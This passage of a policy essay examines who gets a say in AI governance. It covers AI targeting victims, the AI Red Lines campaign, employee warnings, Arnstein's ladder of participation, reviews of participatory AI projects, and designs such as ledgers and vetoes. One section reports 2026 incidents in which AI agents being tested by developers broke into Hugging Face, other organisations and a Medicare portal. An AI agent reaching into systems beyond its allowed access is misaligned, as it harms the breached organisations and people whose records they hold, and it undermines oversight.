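Victims of AI targeting also have trouble showing that AI was involved. A family in Gaza can see that a bomb destroyed their home, but not whether software chose the home as a target. Much of the public evidence about Lavender comes from the Israeli officers who used it. A treaty could help by requiring armies to record how they selected each target, though survivors would benefit only if someone outside the army could inspect the records.

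### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines covers dangers well beyond weapons and urges governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, along with more than 50 organisations. These numbers come from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that invites readers to join the campaign.

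If everyone alive is exposed to these dangers, nearly all the signatories are too, so they aren't simply speaking for others. But their names carry weight because they are eminent, not because they have a greater stake than anyone else in avoiding, for example, an engineered pandemic. On some of the narrower dangers listed, such as mass surveillance or the manipulation of children, many signatories are speaking mainly for other people. The essay says the public took part in a consultation and a poll, which show some support but gave the public little part in choosing the prohibitions.

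Eminent signatories may still be the best spokespeople for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. They can get a hearing at the UN within a day, and the scientists among them can judge technical claims that most people can't. But they may choose red lines that matter to people like themselves. A benefit claimant, for example, might have put secret risk scores near the top of the list.

The essay separates prohibited uses, such as social scoring, from behaviours a system must be incapable of, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Banning a use limits deployment, but banning a behaviour comes much closer to limiting development, because the company would have to prove before release that its system will never do it, whatever a user types. The essay says that developers of today's large language models probably can't prove this, in which case they should design different systems.

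California's governor vetoed AB 1064 because it set a similar standard for children's companion chatbots. The essay responds that nuclear operators must show a very low chance of an accident before they start a plant, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. This principle is reasonable for catastrophic risks, but it is extremely demanding, and other governments may be no more willing than California's governor to adopt it.

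Supporters have also described the 2026 deadline in different ways. The call itself is for an international political agreement, which might not be binding. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, interviewed in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, hoped that governments would use a UN resolution or ministerial statement by the end of 2026 to launch negotiations on a binding treaty. No general agreement of either kind appears to have followed. The convention's members have given themselves until 2028 on autonomous weapons, which are one of the campaign's examples.

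### Warnings from employees

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. Like the signatories of the Red Lines call, they are exposed to any catastrophe along with everyone else. They are also paid for work that helps create the risk. This gives them a conflict of interest, but it also makes a warning from them more striking, because a slowdown could cost them money.

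An employee can testify about what she has seen, such as a test her company skipped, and outsiders have few other ways to learn this. But a legislator should treat her prediction that AI will cause a disaster as an expert's forecast, not as testimony about something she witnessed. Unlike eminent signatories, employees can also put pressure on a company by refusing to work on a model. If enough of them refused, the company might have to delay the model, although that would not bind its competitors.

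Governments and international bodies have begun using such warnings in place of victims' testimony. In a joint appeal on 25 August, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross argued that states could not stay passive when the technology's own developers wanted limits, according to Truthout's *The UN and Red Cross Are Calling for Restrictions on AI Drones*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its title is similar to that of the employees' letter, but that doesn't show that the letter persuaded him. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Both promises were voluntary, so the employees had not won a binding limit.

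### When developers' agents reached outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 supported these warnings. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Agents also reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

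The immediate victims of the first two incidents were organisations, which have lawyers and security staff and don't need a survivors' movement. The Medicare portal is more worrying for individuals, because the scheme holds information about millions of people. A patient could not tell whether an agent had seen her records. She would depend on the government or the developer to find out and tell her, much like someone on the SyRI register.

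Officials and companies made most of the demands that followed. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. The FTC confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies that month, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. OpenAI paused some of its training and called for mandatory national rules. A pause can prevent harm while it lasts, but the company decides when to end it.

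The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, so a law like Adam's Law, which controls what companies offer to the public, would not have applied. To prevent such incidents, a binding limit would have to cover how companies train and test their systems. The chatbot laws that bereaved families won contain almost no rules on training or testing.

### Whether present and future victims compete

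Some critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also wanted regulation, but aimed at what companies were already doing.

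Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, argue that people worried about near-term harms and people worried about long-term harms can support the same policies for different reasons, without settling which harms matter more. Independent audits are a plausible example. A rejected jobseeker needs someone to inspect hiring software for bias, and a person who fears a catastrophe needs someone to inspect a new model for dangerous abilities. The inspections would differ, but both require a law that gives outside inspectors access to the systems.

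There is some evidence of such an alliance. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, criticised the Geneva outcome alongside human rights groups and said that autonomous weapons were already enabling atrocities. Hawley opened the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and had earlier chaired the hearing where Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified about their sons.

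The rules the two groups want do not always overlap. A cap on computing power would not help a claimant whom existing software has wrongly refused, and a right to appeal that refusal would not slow the training of a new model. The autonomous weapons talks show how a rule written for a future danger can leave out people already being harmed. States that wanted a narrow text are at least as responsible for that omission as the campaigners, who have often spoken about Gaza.

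Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

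The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger reduces fear of another among ordinary readers. The evidence covers only the immediate effect of reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

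The experiments can't show what happens to money or legislative time. A survey respondent can be very worried about both dangers, but a committee has limited time to divide between engineered pandemics and benefit fraud software, and a foundation has a limited budget. Researchers would need to follow hearings, bills and grants over several years to find out whether one cause takes resources from the other. They would also have to allow for growth in the total, since interest in catastrophe may bring in donors and legislators who would otherwise have ignored AI.

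## Being consulted and having a decision

Campaign groups asked governments to let civil society take part in the talks on autonomous weapons. A government could agree to this and listen to the groups without changing anything in response.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known account of this problem is Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. She ranked what officials offered residents by how much power it gave them:

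1. Manipulation: officials put residents on a committee to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat a complaint as a fault in the person complaining.
3. Informing: officials tell residents what is planned.
4. Consultation: officials ask residents for their opinions.
5. Placation: residents get a few seats or an advisory role, but officials keep the decision.
6. Partnership: residents and officials negotiate and share decisions.
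7. Delegated power: residents hold a majority or a veto over a particular programme.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme.

In one of her examples of therapy, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a seriously ill baby home, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to childcare sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

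People have decision power, meaning a formal ability to make, block or enforce a rule, only from the sixth rung up. On the first five rungs, officials can reject everything they hear. Cynthia Montoya barely reached the fourth rung while Colorado's legislators were drafting their chatbot bill.

Consultation can still be useful. Planners in Denver wanted to teach residents to avoid overpriced local shops, until residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions instead. But these planners were willing to listen, and the power to decide matters most when the people in charge are unwilling to.

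Because the ladder ranks roles in planning a programme, it also has no rung for a bereaved family that has no seat on any board or committee but can sue a company.

### The review of 80 projects

Most AI projects that call themselves participatory stay below Arnstein's line. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research articles that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They counted which decisions participants could influence:

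- All 80 projects took input on the user interface.
- Eight involved participants in setting the system's scope and purpose.
- Eight took input on the model itself, such as which features it used.
- Three involved community members throughout the project.
- None let participants rule out AI.

Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One practitioner told the researchers, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing.

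The finding that nobody could rule out AI partly results from how the researchers chose the articles. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The sample is also weak evidence about unions and city councils, because they rarely write up their work for computing conferences.

According to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, the review showed that the vast majority of projects consulted people on narrow details. The post adds that even good participation often ends at launch, when control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. This is a serious gap, because the company may later retrain the system or sell it for a new purpose.

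*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers a newer collection of 131 projects. It includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so it can't show how rare such influence is. Even among these projects, people took part less often in developing or training a model than in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) includes Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI among its examples. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. Participants' views influenced the training, but Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model.

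### How an institution can absorb testimony

Public bodies often consult people at length and then go ahead as planned. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith:

1. A public body can account only for the participation it has recorded.
2. It chooses the categories for that record, such as attendance or comments on data security, before it meets anyone.
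3. The demands that would restrict it most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, don't fit those categories.

The body can then report truthfully that it consulted the community, although its records contain nothing it has to act on. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". They conclude that better-run meetings can't solve the problem, and that authority over an institution must exist outside it before any consultation begins.

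The evidence is the wording of 22 documents from three American cases. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using software to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and cited six project meetings. But an evaluation shows that the "external stakeholders" at these meetings were people such as service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents records that any family whose data the software uses took part, or mentions the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of danger.

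The Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. In 2021 it passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police could use new surveillance technology, but the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define.

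Oakland, California, is a counterexample. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions: the law allowed for refusal before any particular proposal came up, the commission is independent of the police, the city has to justify each purchase, and compliance is reviewed every year. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

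These cases support only part of the conclusion. Detroit's councillors heard the demand to stop using facial recognition and voted it down, so a missing category in the records doesn't explain the result. Petty lost a vote, as anyone in a democracy can. Allegheny fits the explanation better because the families' objection was never recorded.

Oakland has all four conditions, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Its commission only advises, which puts it on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, and the council holds the power to refuse. Pandey and Saxena show that Oakland's law gives consultation a stronger legal position, but they don't show how much surveillance it has prevented or describe a purchase that the commission stopped.

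The claim that authority must exist beforehand also seems too strong. In the 1960s Philadelphia showed residents a finished application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked them to endorse it. A community spokesman threatened to organise a protest against it. The city then gave residents time to review the application and accepted their rewritten section on participation word for word. The residents had no formal power when the process began, but they could endanger the city's grant. Arnstein reports that residents gained a significant share of power in only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities, and in all but one of those they got it by making angry demands.

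Pandey and Saxena accept that one well-designed project could refute them if it made a public body accountable without outside legal authority. They found none in the studies they reviewed, but this is weak evidence because so few projects have offered participants any authority. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that consultation can improve the decisions of a willing institution, but a group facing an unwilling one needs some power that the institution can't take away. Robodebt's victims, for example, had social security law and the courts.

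### What a group can make happen

The designs below give a group different powers, and each can fail in its own way.

| Design | What the group can make happen | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | A vote on each decision | Other members can outvote a minority, and the delegate may not represent the group |
| Duty to give reasons for rejecting advice | A written answer | Officials can find a plausible reason for a decision they have already made |
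| Right to trigger an investigation | An inquiry that the regulator can't refuse to open | A regulator that is short of staff or close to the industry may look no further than it must |
| Private right to sue | A court ruling on whether someone broke a rule | Lawsuits are expensive, and a settlement can end one before any ruling |
| Ballot initiative | A new rule, if most voters agree | Collecting signatures costs money, and a small group needs strangers' votes |
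| Collective agreement | Terms that bind the employer who signs | Workers need bargaining power, and the agreement expires |
| Veto | A halt until the group consents | Deadlock, or delegates who hold out for a private benefit |

When residents have reserved seats, their influence depends heavily on their share of the total. In New Haven they got a majority, with 11 of 21 seats. Philadelphia's residents got five of the 11 seats on the policy committee, so the other six members could outvote them. They were still in a strong position, because the committee had to settle any disagreement with them before it could send a plan to the city council. They also received more than $20,000 a month to pay for their own planners and organisers, help that Oakland's volunteers didn't have.

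Delegates may also differ from the people they speak for. A federal study in 1968 found that the residents involved in Model Cities mostly came from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement to a plan was weak evidence of what unemployed or young people wanted. Officials can win delegates over, too. According to Arnstein, some mayors boasted privately of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them.

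AI projects have a similar weakness. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) looked at 37 projects and found that researchers or practitioners most often did the recruiting. A group that elects its own delegate avoids this problem, but jobseekers rejected by the same software don't know each other, so they can't hold an election.

Requiring decision-makers to give reasons doesn't give the people they consult the power to decide. The requirement is much stronger when combined with a right to sue, because a court can then overturn a decision if the stated reasons ignore the advice.

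A right to trigger an investigation would go further than the AI Act's right to complain, especially if the regulator had to publish its findings by a deadline. It would help people who suspect that software has treated them unfairly but can't prove it, because a regulator can demand records that they can't. A private right to sue is more useful when the regulator won't act, as with xAI's turbines in Southaven.

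Both of these rights depend on a rule that already exists. A ballot initiative can create that rule, which suits a large exposed group such as residents of a county where companies want to build data centres. It works less well for people depicted in deepfakes, who would have to win over millions of voters who have never been in their position. Companies can also propose measures, as OpenAI did in California.

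A collective agreement can create a rule without a majority of voters, as the Hollywood writers' agreement on AI did. In UTOPIA, an earlier Scandinavian technology design project, workers' influence over new technology rested on a legal agreement backed by their trade unions. *Participatory AI* (2025) similarly finds that participants' gains in recent projects are fragile when they depend on a single project or a provider's goodwill. Benefit claimants and children who use chatbots cannot bargain for such an agreement in the same way, because they have no labour to withdraw.

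All these designs cost money to run. In Malawi, researchers and local partners are setting up community councils to oversee a crisis-reporting system. Travel, translation and pay for participants there cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, according to the OECD.AI post.

### A ledger of what changed

People who give advice often can't find out whether anyone used it. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would link each contribution to any change it led to, and each change to a test.

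Suppose residents notice that a city's image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its street designs. The ledger records their complaint and the developer's fix, along with a set of prompts and a scoring guide so that anyone can check whether the fix worked. The developer runs the same test on every later version. If a version fails, a community representative can use a "capability voucher" to pause that function until the developer repairs it. Residents can also earn credits when their test reveals a fault, and an organisation could turn those credits into payment.

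Mushkani based the design on the published records of four urban AI projects. None fully documented how participants' contributions led to particular changes, and only one reported its terms for paying people.

The ledger would make it harder to claim influence that participants never had, because an auditor could see when a complaint had no change linked to it. But Pandey and Saxena argue that better records don't help if the institution still chooses the categories. A demand not to build the system might stay in the ledger indefinitely with no change linked to it. The vouchers could do more, but only where an organisation has agreed to honour them or a contract requires it to. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is not a legal instrument and that nobody has tested it in long-term use. An organisation might concentrate on filling in the fields, contributors might submit poor tests to earn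 credits, and an employer or agency might use the records to identify critics.

### The UN Global Dialogue and the Citizens' Track

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, said more than 100 countries, 1,800 entities and 2,200 participants took part, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). He acknowledged criticism that the event could not accommodate every member state. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers.

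At a meeting straight after the Dialogue, several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to contribute, and some described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also noted that the people most affected by AI were largely absent, and asked that communities near data centres have a part in decisions. Chagas (2026) argues in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* that the Dialogue reaches organisations that already have the capacity to work with the UN. She cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not engaged in the major discussions on governing AI.

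Better attendance would not have given anyone the power to decide, because the Dialogue leads to a co-chairs' summary, which can't forbid a company or a government to do anything. On Arnstein's ladder, even the ambassadors were only being consulted, although, unlike a content moderator who managed to reach Geneva, they could go home and propose a law.

The proposed Citizens' Track would bring in more people by connecting the Dialogue and the AI summits to public deliberations around the world. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) asks leaders to create "docking points", where they would hear, consider and engage with the conclusions of these deliberations. People could then contribute from their own towns and in their own languages, which would remove two of the barriers that kept people out of Geneva.

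But a government can engage with a recommendation and still reject it, so the track would remain consultative. Requiring the co-chairs to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons, would be a modest improvement, and is probably as much as a forum with no power to make rules can offer.

### Vetoes over named uses

The usual objection to giving affected groups a veto is that the groups would block useful systems, including medical tools whose future patients can't speak up for them. Vetoes can also cause deadlock, as the consensus rule has in the talks on autonomous weapons.

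One reply is to confine the veto to named uses, as Mushkani's vouchers do. If a city used one AI system both to summarise public comments and to score neighbourhoods, residents who distrusted the scores could pause the scoring without stopping the summaries. The pause would end once the system passed an agreed test, so residents couldn't block the scoring indefinitely. But a group could demand a test that no system would pass, so an independent body should probably have the final say on the test.

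This answers much of the objection but not all of it, since the named use may be the one a patient needs. Mushkani and colleagues, who argue for a general right to shape AI, accept that participation may have to be more limited in fields such as healthcare, where technical oversight and legal responsibility are especially important. In such fields, a right to trigger an investigation might protect people while doing less harm than a veto.

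A veto confined to named uses also limits only deployment, so it gives the group no power over training. A veto over training would affect every later use, including those nobody objects to, so the objection to a veto would be much stronger. A veto can also be confined to a place. A town that can refuse a data centre has some power over AI development, but only on its own land.
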